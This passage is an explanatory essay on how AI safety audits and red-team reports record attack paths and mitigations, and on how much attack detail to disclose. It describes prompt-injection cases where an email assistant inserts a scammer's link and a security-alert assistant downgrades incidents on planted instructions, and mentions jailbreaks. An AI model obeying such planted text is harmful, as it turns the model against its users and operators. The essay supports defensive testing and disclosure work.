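# Attack routes and mitigations in AI safety audit reports, and how much attack detail to disclose

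## What an audit finding records about attack and defence

AI safety audits and red-team exercises look for ways an AI system could cause harm, whether through its own failures or through misuse. Both usually end in a written report made up of findings, each of which describes one weakness and the evidence for it. A full finding also contains an exploitation path, which is the sequence of steps that leads from an attacker's capabilities to the resulting harm, and a mitigation, which is a measure that removes the weakness, blocks a step of the path or limits the harm. Steps that let an engineer reproduce a fault can also let an attacker exploit it, and people in the field disagree about how much of the path to publish.

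### Audits and red teams

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper calls for auditors of the leading AI companies to be external, to see non-public information, and to examine matters beyond the AI model, such as information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

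A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the name to the US military of the 1960s, which used it to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Feffer and colleagues thought this definition too vague to base rules on, and the exercises they reviewed differed in purpose, method and what happened to the results. They also relay a warning from the older security literature that red teaming is not an audit, because people who feel audited may share less about their weaknesses. An auditor can still use a red team's findings as evidence, and a finding can have the same parts whether an auditor or a red team wrote it.

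### Scores and single bad outputs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that gives many models comparable scores. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on their experience on Microsoft's AI Red Team, write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that benchmarks cover harms people have already defined. Red teaming takes much more human labour, but it can find new kinds of harm and harms specific to one product. A benchmark score helps a buyer compare models, but it does not show how any harm came about, so an engineer cannot tell from the score alone what to change.

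When a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, produces a single dangerous answer, the tester does not yet know how often that prompt would work, why it worked or which similar prompts would also work. People may not even agree that the answer is harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues list these unknowns and point out that ordinary software vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, explainable and easier to grade. To test an image generator for gender bias, they had to send each prompt 50 times and label the people in the pictures by hand, because one picture of a male boss is little evidence of bias.

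A single output can still be useful as evidence that a behaviour can occur. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept that some red teaming serves only as this kind of "existence proof". Such a proof can justify further testing, but it gives no basis for ranking the problem against others or for telling later whether a fix worked.

### Microsoft's scheme

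Microsoft's team, which had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, describes its attacks with one set of components. The system is the model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The techniques are the methods the actor uses. They are grouped into broader stages called tactics and come with a procedure, which lists the steps to reproduce the attack. The weakness is the part of the system that makes the attack possible, the impact is the consequence, and the mitigation is the remedy. The actor need not be hostile, and in one of the five published case studies it is a distressed person who turns to a chatbot for help.

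Different attacks can exploit the same weakness, and a single weakness may need several mitigations. One case study describes an attack that placed instructions inside an image, and another describes an attack that gave the model a false assurance about its task. Both attribute the result to insufficient safety training. When the team found that an outdated component in a video-processing service let an attacker reach internal resources, the service's developers updated the component to remove the known fault and isolated it from the network to limit the damage from any later fault.

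At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. This may explain why none of the five summaries in the published case studies has a line for mitigation, even though the scheme includes it, and why only the account of the video service describes a fix. Because the teams are separate, a finding also has to make sense to people who were not there when the attack succeeded.

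### One finding, field by field

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it and puts a malicious link in the summary. The example stops at the impact, and other sources supply the rest of what a complete finding would need.

The attacker here can email the victim but has no account on the victim's system and no special access to the model. A finding should state these assumptions at the top, since a weakness that any stranger can exploit is more urgent than one that only an administrator can. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of AI and conventional red-teaming, recommends defining the assumed attacker as specifically as possible and then ranking weaknesses by risk and likelihood of exploitation.

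The system comprises the model, the mailbox and the application that displays the summary. A test of the model alone could miss the attack, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) complains that current practice has narrowed to model-level flaws. The finding must also identify the product precisely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need the model, its version, the channel the tester used to reach it and the location. Most of the 12 reporting systems it surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

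The weakness is that language models often fail to separate instructions from the data they process. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in material that a model reads, turning the model against its user or operator. The user is the victim in the email case, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is typically the one attacking the safeguards.

The tester gives an attack success rate as evidence, which is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. Here a tester might send a few hundred versions of the email and count the summaries that contain the link. The count means little without the number of tries allowed. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, the chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues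 take the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The first method succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second had only one response per request. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the first method is better.

The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can also distort the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system. The email case mostly avoids this problem because checking whether the link is in the summary is much easier than judging whether a chemistry answer is dangerous.

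The instructions given to testers also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) calls an attack success rate reported without them "uninterpretable", and adds that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for. If a report has no findings about email, for example, that may only be because nobody tested it.

The impact depends on where the link leads, since it could steal data or install malware. Severity also depends on the attack path and how easy it is to exploit. In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as "Critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data with no action by that user, and as "Important" if the user has to click. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue. The scammer's link needs a click, so data theft by this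 route would rate as "Important", but it would become "Critical" if the attacker found a way to send the data out automatically.

Mitigations can act at almost every step. Most of those below come from Microsoft's *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025). Microsoft was previewing the mail filter in July 2026. The click-time check is part of the email protection that Microsoft (2026) describes in its guidance on AI-themed attacks. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) covers the rule on outside mail.

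| Step of the exploitation path | Mitigation that blocks or limits it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The scammer's email reaches the inbox | A filter isolates mail that carries malicious instructions for an AI system | Messages the filter fails to recognise |
| The assistant takes in the email | A policy rule bars the assistant from using mail from outside domains | Mail from a hijacked account inside the organisation |
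| The model follows the hidden instruction | Markers set untrusted text apart, and a safety classifier screens it | The share of attempts that still work |
| The link appears in the summary | The application refuses to produce certain untrusted links | Links to sites that the application trusts |
| The user clicks | A scanner checks the destination at that moment | Malicious sites that the scanner does not recognise, or applications it does not cover |
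| The attacker obtains data | Permissions limit which data the assistant can reach | Whatever the assistant may still read |

A safety classifier is a separate automated system that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs. Like the markers around untrusted text, it is what Microsoft calls a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail. Permissions and link blocking are deterministic defences, which stop a particular kind of attack however the model behaves. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but they can also prevent legitimate uses. For example, an assistant that ignores all outside email can't summarise a customer's emailed complaint.

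Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. Suppose markers and a classifier cut the success rate per email to 1%. The scammer can still write to 392 people as easily as to one, and by the earlier arithmetic would then very probably get a link into at least one summary. A finding that gives only the improved rate therefore makes the residual risk look smaller than it is.

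The last field records the retest, in which testers repeat the attack and variants of it against the altered system. They need the same number of tries and the same judge as before, or the two rates are not comparable. They also need the variants, because a developer could pass a test on the original emails by blocking their wording.

### Why record the path and the mitigation together

One reason to record the attack path is that it shows whether the weakness matters. All text that enters a language model influences its output, and Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data theft. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with harms that could plausibly occur and work backwards to the attack routes, because this makes it more likely that the findings are relevant to real risks. A demonstrated path proves that harm is possible,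 but testers may miss a path because they lack time or imagination.

The path also shows where to intervene. In the email example, this is perhaps the most persuasive reason to record it, because the underlying weakness cannot be fully fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues say one must assume that a model given untrusted input can produce arbitrary output, and in its guidance for developers Microsoft recommends treating indirect prompt injection as inevitable and designing systems to contain it. A finding that named only the weakness would leave the product team with a problem it cannot solve. If the finding also lists the steps of the attack, the team can see several places to break the chain, most of them outside the model.

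Finally, a recorded attack path gives testers a definite attack to rerun against the fix. After Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, reported a way to make an assistant leak data through an image, Microsoft blocked that route and then took similar steps against related ones, including certain untrusted links. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe repeated rounds of attack and repair on Microsoft's Phi-3 models, and caution that a mitigation may introduce new risks.

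These reasons come from practitioners and explain the format, but they don't measure how much faster or better anyone fixes a system that has such a record.

### What different readers need

The engineers who repair the fault need the most operational detail, meaning information that lets a reader carry out the attack. For the email case, that includes the test messages, the assistant's exact version and settings, and probably a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can exploit the weakness. Managers have to decide whether to delay a release or pay for a repair, so the severity, the cost of each mitigation and the residual risk are more useful to them than the wording of the scammer's email. A regulator needs to know what the auditors examined, what the company withheld from them, and whether the evidence supports the company's claims. The public mostly needs the conclusion and some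 reason to trust it.

In rough outline, Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted one. The public would get a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, and the auditor would attest that any summary the company writes is fair. This scheme grants access by seniority, although who needs the attack detail depends on the task. The engineer who has to reproduce the fault is unlikely to sit on the board, and a light redaction that removed the procedure would take out the part this engineer needs most.

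Different readers can also receive the details at different times. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a weakness tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Feffer and colleagues recommend that every red team decide who may see its reports, when and why, and justify withholding or delaying any detail.

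## What reporting standards and forms ask for

Security testers paired attacks with remedies long before anyone red-teamed a language model, and most AI reporting formats adapt that practice. The standards and forms below set out what a tester should write down. They are not evidence that testers comply, or that systems with well-documented findings end up safer. They differ mainly on who should propose the mitigation and how much of the attack the report should include.

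### Penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find ways past its defences. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a long-standing reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the final report should describe the vulnerabilities, rate the risk and give guidance on mitigation. Every finding should have a recommendation that accounts for the root cause. A missing patch might therefore lead to two recommendations, one to install it and another to fix the process that missed it.

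Under the guide, the organisation also tries the fix on a test system first, because a patch can break other things. It later verifies that the live system has the fix, through an audit, a retest or a signed statement from the staff responsible. The signed statement is the cheapest option in the short term, but it is possible that nobody has checked the fix. The guide counts a retest as verification only if it is "a mirror copy of the original test". That rule suits ordinary software, but an AI retest also needs variants of the original test.

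NIST's guide gives the attack path less prominence than the mitigation. Internal reports should contain the test method, the results, the analysis and a plan of action with milestones. The assessors record each action in their own log, with its time, target, tool and command, so an engineer who has to reproduce a fault may need the log as well as the report. The log is also meant to help the organisation tell the testers from a real intruder. The guide warns that such records would give an adversary "a blueprint and roadmap for exploiting the organization's information systems", and recommends encrypting them and limiting access to people whose work requires it.

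### Two reports and a replay

European financial authorities ask for much more. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets a common standard for red-team tests on the live systems behind a financial firm's most important functions. The EU also has a law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Its detailed rules for testing appeared in June 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Delegated Regulation on threat-led penetration testing published in OJ* (2025).

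Under these European Union rules, the red team attacks for at least 12 weeks. The blue team, the staff who defend the firm's systems, officially learns of the test only when the attack phase ends. The red team must submit its report within four weeks of that point. The blue team reads that report and must submit its own within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase. By the same deadline, the two teams must replay their actions together.

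The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks for the attack paths that failed as well as those that succeeded. A failed path may show the firm which defences held. The report must also disclose any "leg-up", meaning help the firm's test organisers gave the attackers when they were stuck. Without this, a reader could overestimate how easily an outsider would get in. The guidance also asks how skilled the attacker had to be. A team imitating a hostile state, for example, might report that an intermediate hacker with existing tools would have succeeded. Finally, the testers describe what they could have done with more time.

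The red team makes separate recommendations for individual findings and for root causes. Recommendations for findings must be specific enough to carry out, but those for root causes can be less specific and offer options, since the firm may have several ways to deal with an underlying problem.

The defenders' report has no real counterpart in the AI formats. For each attack step, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks the defenders to report what they detected, what their logs contain and what they changed. If they missed a step, they should explain why the existing controls did not work. They may accept a finding in full or in part, add to it, or reject it with reasons. They may also agree that a weakness exists but oppose the proposed remedy, perhaps because of constraints the attackers didn't know about. Microsoft's scheme for AI findings has a component for the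 mitigation but none for this kind of reply.

The same guidance includes a minimal sample form that pairs an attack with its defence. It has spaces for the name of the attack activity, an identifier, a description, any recent detection, a possible detection and a possible prevention. For the email assistant described earlier, the defenders might write that the mail filter did not flag the message, that a log of the assistant's inputs would have shown it, and that a rule against outside mail would have stopped it. The product team would then learn of a gap in monitoring that the attackers could not have seen from outside.

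After the replay, the teams work together on further questions, including attacks they had no chance to try. The ECB calls this purple teaming, and its *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) says the weaknesses they identify should go into the remediation plan. For every finding, the DORA rules require that plan to describe the shortcoming, its root cause, the proposed measures with their priority and expected completion, and the staff responsible. Because the replay feeds into the plan, it comes too early to retest the repairs.

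Both reports are highly confidential. The authority's test managers can request a version without sensitive information, which the ECB defines to include anything someone could readily use to attack the firm's systems. The firm must still let them read the complete report on its premises, so the authority can check the operational detail without keeping a copy that might leak.

This is probably the most complete format discussed here, but it is slow. The attack phase, the reports and the replay can take 22 weeks, and the remediation plan comes after that. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would struggle to finish one cycle before the system changed.

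### Catalogues, classes and instances

Two nonprofits publish catalogues that give AI testers shared terms for attacks and defences. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, lists the main risks for applications built on language models and for AI agents. Its entries include example attack scenarios and preventive measures. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which lists the techniques attackers use against AI systems and links them to mitigations.

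OWASP's 2025 list for language models and ATLAS both cover prompt injection. In one OWASP scenario, a model summarises a web page containing hidden instructions that make it leak the user's conversation. The preventive measures include limiting what the model can access, marking outside content as untrusted and requiring human approval for risky actions. ATLAS lists prompt injection as a technique, distinguishes direct from indirect forms, and links it to mitigations such as guardrails that filter a model's inputs and outputs.

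A tester who found the flaw in the email assistant could take the attack's name and a list of possible defences from either catalogue. But a finding has to pair attacks with mitigations for one product, and the catalogues do so for a whole class of weakness, so neither would show whether this assistant reads outside mail or whether its application blocks untrusted links.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that reports distinguish types of weakness from specific vulnerabilities, as conventional security already does. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each specific vulnerability an identifier. The paper proposes treating an AI weakness that nobody can patch as a class, and reporting each specific implementation of an attack on it as a separate vulnerability.

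Developers can often fix an ordinary software bug with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them, for more than a decade with little progress on robust image classifiers. There are precedents outside AI, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that experts consider unpatchable in general. The industry patches specific exploits where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence.

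If a report had only one entry for the email assistant's weakness, the product team would have to either leave it open forever or close it after blocking a single route, which would wrongly suggest that the problem was solved. With separate entries for the instance and the class, the team can close the instance after a successful retest and keep the class open as a residual risk. Designers of the next product would then know not to rely on the model to resist such attacks.

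It isn't always clear where one instance ends and the next begins. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted for FLARE-AI warned that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs could flood a reporting system. They suggested grouping reports by similarity of meaning, since exact matching would miss most duplicates. Users of online AI services often can't see which version they are using, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw once the provider has changed the system, so a record of an instance needs a date as well as a product name.

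### Penetration tests for AI behaviour

The catalogues don't specify when an attack on an AI system counts as a success. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) is a proposal that addresses this question. In a conventional test, the proof of success is usually some form of access, such as opening a restricted file or gaining administrator rights, but someone who manipulates an AI system may do serious damage without gaining any access.

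Their example is an assistant that helps a company's security staff sort through alerts. An outside attacker has no account and cannot alter the model, but can write text that the assistant will later read, for instance on a web page or in a file name. In that text, the attacker instructs automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant follows this instruction, it may downgrade a serious incident so that no human analyst looks at it in time, even though the attacker hasn't broken into any system.

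Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore replace the exploit path with an influence path, which is a feasible sequence of actions that lets the attacker affect the system's behaviour. A finding needs a complete exploitation path, which consists of an influence path, a behaviour that the attacker induces through it, and an operational objective that the behaviour violates. An objective is an outcome or constraint that the system is supposed to preserve. Here, the objective might be that nobody downgrades a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation.

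The tester defines what counts as failure before the test begins. The tester first runs the assistant without the planted text to confirm that it normally escalates the alert, then adds the text and repeats the run many times. The tester records the model version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved, its permissions and the settings that control randomness. The proposal sets no minimum success rate, because a rare failure can still be unacceptable if its consequences are severe. Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and report no results from a real test.

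In their minimum record, the tester states nine things: the threat model, the objective, the part of the system open to influence, the attack scenario, the induced behaviour, how it violated the objective, the evidence that others can reproduce the behaviour, the impact and the remedy. The record does not include a retest, although the data on reproduction would make one possible.

The proposal also covers weaker outcomes. An attack may work only under certain settings, or change the system's behaviour without violating any objective. If the system fails but the tester can't show a feasible attack, the result is classed as an ordinary model failure. If no attack succeeds, the report can claim only that the tested scenarios did not work. These categories let testers report a strange output without overstating it, which addresses the problem of single bad outputs discussed earlier.

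For the alert assistant, remedies based on the attack path include separating trusted instructions from outside text, limiting the assistant's permissions, checking its summaries against the original alert data and requiring human confirmation before any downgrade. As in the email case, most of these changes are outside the model.

As a format for safety audits, the proposal has two weaknesses. Its results depend on objectives written beforehand, so a developer could exclude a real harm by leaving it off the list. It also counts only failures that an attacker causes. The distressed chatbot user in Microsoft's case study is not attacking anyone, so a bad response to that person would fall outside the definition however much harm it did. An auditor would need another kind of finding for such cases.

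### FLARE-AI and reports from outsiders

The formats described so far are for testers with a contract or at least permission. Outside researchers and users also report many flaws, and they have to fill in whatever form the developer provides. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, checking which of 29 kinds of information each one covers. The table shows seven of the 12 alongside FLARE-AI.

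| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic, vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google, AI vulnerability form | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
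| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields is a poor guide to how much a form collects. OpenAI's security form has the fewest fields in the survey but covers more kinds of information than the company's longer content form. The information that forms leave out matters more than their length. Recipients wanted details about version, access channel and location, which most forms don't ask for separately. They also wanted to know whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, because that affects how urgently they must act. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a security body at Carnegie Mellon University, ask about this.

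Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers and 14 academics. People who report flaws wanted a short form, because long ones discourage reporting, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to sort and act on them.

FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both groups. Six fields are required: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters willing to do more can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence, supporting files and plans for publication. The form accepts every kind of flaw, following a proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025).

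The reporter first states whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine what the reporter sees next. If the flaw involves such material, the normal submission stops and the reporter is directed to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime.

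Once the report is complete, the reporter can download it or send it to several recipients at once, including developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. Sending a report to several developers should help with flaws that affect many models, because the survey found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors. The system is designed to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. It stores no reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal.

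FLARE-AI differs most from conventional test reports in how it handles mitigation. The survey lists steps to reduce or repair the risk among the information a form may collect, but the published description of FLARE-AI's report structure has no field for them. The paper's sample report concerns the theft of part of a model through its public interface. It covers the attacker's level of access, the severity, an outline of the method and the disclosure plan, but proposes no remedy.

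This omission is defensible because outsiders usually can't see how a commercial system works. Some of the academics doubted that reporters could even tell whether a flaw came from the training data or from the system's hidden instructions, and a remedy based on a guess about the cause might waste the developer's time. But an optional field would add little work, and some outside researchers know which defences have worked elsewhere.

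If the reporter supplies only the attack, the developer has to supply the mitigation. FLARE-AI is designed to let recipients send status updates to the reporter, and one of the formats it supports can mark a flaw as remediated. From that status alone, the reporter would not know what the developer changed or which variants of the attack to retest.

It is not yet known whether the FLARE-AI form increases the number of reports or helps recipients deal with them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave this to future work. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer terms and more options to answer "unknown".

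## Arguments for and against publishing attack detail

FLARE-AI reserves the full technical details for developers, which is one position in a debate security researchers have had since the 1990s. Some would publish everything at once, including a working proof of concept. Others prefer coordinated disclosure, which gives the developer time to fix the flaw before the details are published. More cautious people would tell the public about the class of attack and the defence but leave out the operational detail. The most restrictive view is that some findings should stay with a small group permanently.

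### The software dispute

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw usually told the vendor privately and waited. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, a clearinghouse that checked reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was ready. Schneier (2001), in the monthly security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, blamed this arrangement for flaws that went unfixed for years. Vendors knew CERT would not publish before the fix, so they had no reason to hurry, and some threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

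Frustrated researchers, who had both a professional and a public interest in disclosure, began to publish flaws on open mailing lists. *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of 1990s hackers, describes full disclosure as one of the ways those hackers won acceptance as security experts. Linux Today's *Bug Fixes Have No Profit Margin* reported that CERT changed its own policy in October 2000 to give vendors 45 days before it published a flaw, even if no fix existed.

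The programmer and cryptographer D. J. Bernstein opposed giving programmers a grace period before disclosure. In an online discussion, Bernstein (2001) argued that immediate disclosure with a working exploit "punishes the programmer for his bad code". Punishment makes sense mainly as a deterrent. It might make programmers more careful in future, but it doesn't protect people who are using the faulty program while its author repairs it.

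Opponents of publishing attack detail thought that unskilled attackers gained most from it. Heiser (2001), a magazine columnist, agreed with a conference speaker who had said that full disclosure created armies of would-be hackers without improving security. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, made the fullest case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). The essay followed a year in which five worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, had done billions of dollars of damage. All five used flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some copied the published code down to the file names.

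Culp also denied that the instructions helped defenders, because an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works. He argued that publication had not frightened users into installing patches either, since the worms still spread after vendors had released the patches, in some cases a year earlier. He favored telling the public which products a flaw affects, how much damage it allows and how to protect against it.

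The copied file names show that the people who wrote the worms used published material, but not how many worms there would have been without it. Culp accepted that skilled attackers would go on writing worms.

Schneier answered a month later that vendors ignore anything less than full detail. A vendor can deny a flaw if the researcher publishes only a vague warning, or call it theoretical if the researcher explains the science but releases no code. He gave the example of Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in an Intel video encryption system but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the flaw theoretical, and its customers could not tell who was right. Schneier added that demonstration code is the only way to check that a patch works.

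Even so, Schneier would have given the vendor a few weeks' notice, and thought distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible. Schneier also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws that could cause serious harm in critical systems such as air traffic control. The newsletter's position is therefore closer to coordinated disclosure than to Bernstein's position.

### The same positions in AI

Jailbreak researchers are split along similar lines. Many post their jailbreaks on the social network X, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work at the research programme MATS and the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, want coordinated disclosure instead. Researchers would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. They could then describe their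 work at a high level, but would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. This limit on detail is much like Culp's.

Some AI developers also restrict disclosure indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. The programmes' terms forbid participants to disclose flaws without consent, even after the flaws are fixed.

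A single organisation may use all of these approaches. In August 2026, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that generally gives developers up to 60 days to deal with a security vulnerability before publication. For behavioural flaws, such as a model's tendency to flatter or manipulate users, Transluce decides case by case and may publish without notice. It may give developers more specific information than the public, and may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially where no patch is feasible.

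### A simple calculation

Schneier graphed the danger from a security flaw over time. The area under the line, which he called the "Window of Exposure", is the total danger over the flaw's lifetime. People who favour secrecy try to reduce that area by keeping the danger low, while people who favour publication try to shorten the time it lasts.

In an illustrative model, the expected number of attacks equals the weekly attack rate times the number of weeks until the flaw is fixed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers use a little-known flaw once a week and a published one three times a week. The developer takes 12 weeks to fix the flaw without pressure, and three weeks if it treats the problem as urgent.

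| What happens | Attacks per week | Weeks | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder stays silent | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| The finder publishes everything at once | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The finder reports privately and the developer acts | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The finder reports privately and the developer ignores it | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| The finder publishes, but no fix exists (first 12 weeks) | 3 | 12 | 36 |

In this example, publication leads to fewer attacks than silence because it triples the attack rate but cuts the repair time to a quarter. If an easy-to-use tool raised the rate to five attacks a week, publication would lead to 15 attacks, more than silence would. The case for immediate publication therefore depends on attackers responding less strongly than developers do.

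The case for private reports depends on developers acting on them. If a developer acts with probability *q*, a private report leads to 3*q* + 12(1 − *q*) expected attacks, or 12 − 9*q*. This is below the 9 expected from publication when *q* is greater than one third. Schneier's account of the years before full disclosure suggests a low *q*. Similarly, in October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of chemical-weapon instructions, and received only an automated reply, though one unanswered email is weak evidence about developers in general.

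A deadline is meant to raise *q*, but enforcing it against a developer who misses it can lead to more attacks. Suppose the finder waits six weeks, roughly CERT's 45 days, and then publishes because the developer has done nothing. There are six attacks before publication and nine after it, and the total of 15 is higher than if the finder had published at the start or never published. But if the deadline leads nine in ten developers to act within three weeks, the average falls to 4.2 attacks.

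Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this effect in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A public body sets a protected period, during which the flaw stays secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically releases it later than would be best for society, because it bears only part of its customers' losses. The public body can therefore do better by shortening the period than by leaving the timing to the vendor. Arora and colleagues also find that a longer period does not always produce a better patch, although one might expect a rushed vendor to write a bad one.

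Publishing only the class of attack could lead to few attacks or many, depending on how quickly the developer fixes the flaw. If publication raises the attack rate only to 1.5 a week and the developer still fixes the flaw in three weeks, there are 4.5 attacks. If the developer dismisses the description as theoretical and takes the full 12 weeks, there are 18. Culp and Schneier disagreed about which outcome was more likely. A finder can avoid much of the problem by giving the developer the details and the public only the class.

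The argument for permanently restricting attack detail depends on the last row of the table, where no fix is available. In that case, publication leads to 36 attacks in 12 weeks, compared with 12 without publication, and the gap keeps growing.

### What the calculation leaves out

The row for silence applies only if nobody else finds the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes a researcher who reported a software bug in 2026 and learned that ten others had reported it within six weeks. They seem to have used AI tools that lead people to the same bugs. Criminals can use similar tools. If they found the flaw after four weeks and the rate then rose to three attacks a week, silence or a private report that the developer ignored would lead to 28 attacks rather than 12.

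*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game in which vendors disclose a flaw by releasing an update, users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble, and a hacker looks for flaws to exploit. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search easily. This is presumably because, when searching is hard, an update points the hacker to a flaw they would not otherwise have found. By that logic, AI tools that make searching easier strengthen the case for disclosure.

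The same tools make it harder to release a fix without revealing the attack. The researcher in the Tom's Hardware article used AI to build an exploit in 30 minutes for an already patched flaw in a popular web framework. Under Culp's compromise, the vendor releases a patch but keeps the attack method quiet. This gives users little time to install the patch if attackers can work out the method from it. An article presented in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore calls for faster and more automated repair. Users of a hosted AI model never receive the patch, so attackers would have to learn about the change by testing the model.

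The calculation also leaves out what users can do before a fix arrives, such as switching off a feature or choosing another product. Schneier rightly argued that people who don't know about a flaw make security decisions on poor information, but a warning about the class of attack would usually be enough to inform those decisions. The benefit to users is therefore a better argument for prompt warnings than for publishing working exploits.

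Publishing attack detail may put pressure on developers that lasts long after one flaw is repaired. In his newsletter, Schneier credited full disclosure with getting a whole industry to fix flaws quickly instead of belittling them. If so, nine attacks today could prevent many more later. But this was his judgement from experience, and the industry had other reasons to improve in the same years, such as the growth of the internet.

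Other developers can also learn from a published flaw and avoid building it into their own products. Private sharing gives this benefit only to the people who are told. In 2001 Schneier worried that CERT was creating a class of insiders by telling its paying subscribers about flaws before everyone else. In 2026 Anthropic used a similar arrangement on a larger scale, limiting access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, to roughly 50 organisations. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said this was in many respects the responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged, but expressed reservations about what the public was given.

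### Who can use the information

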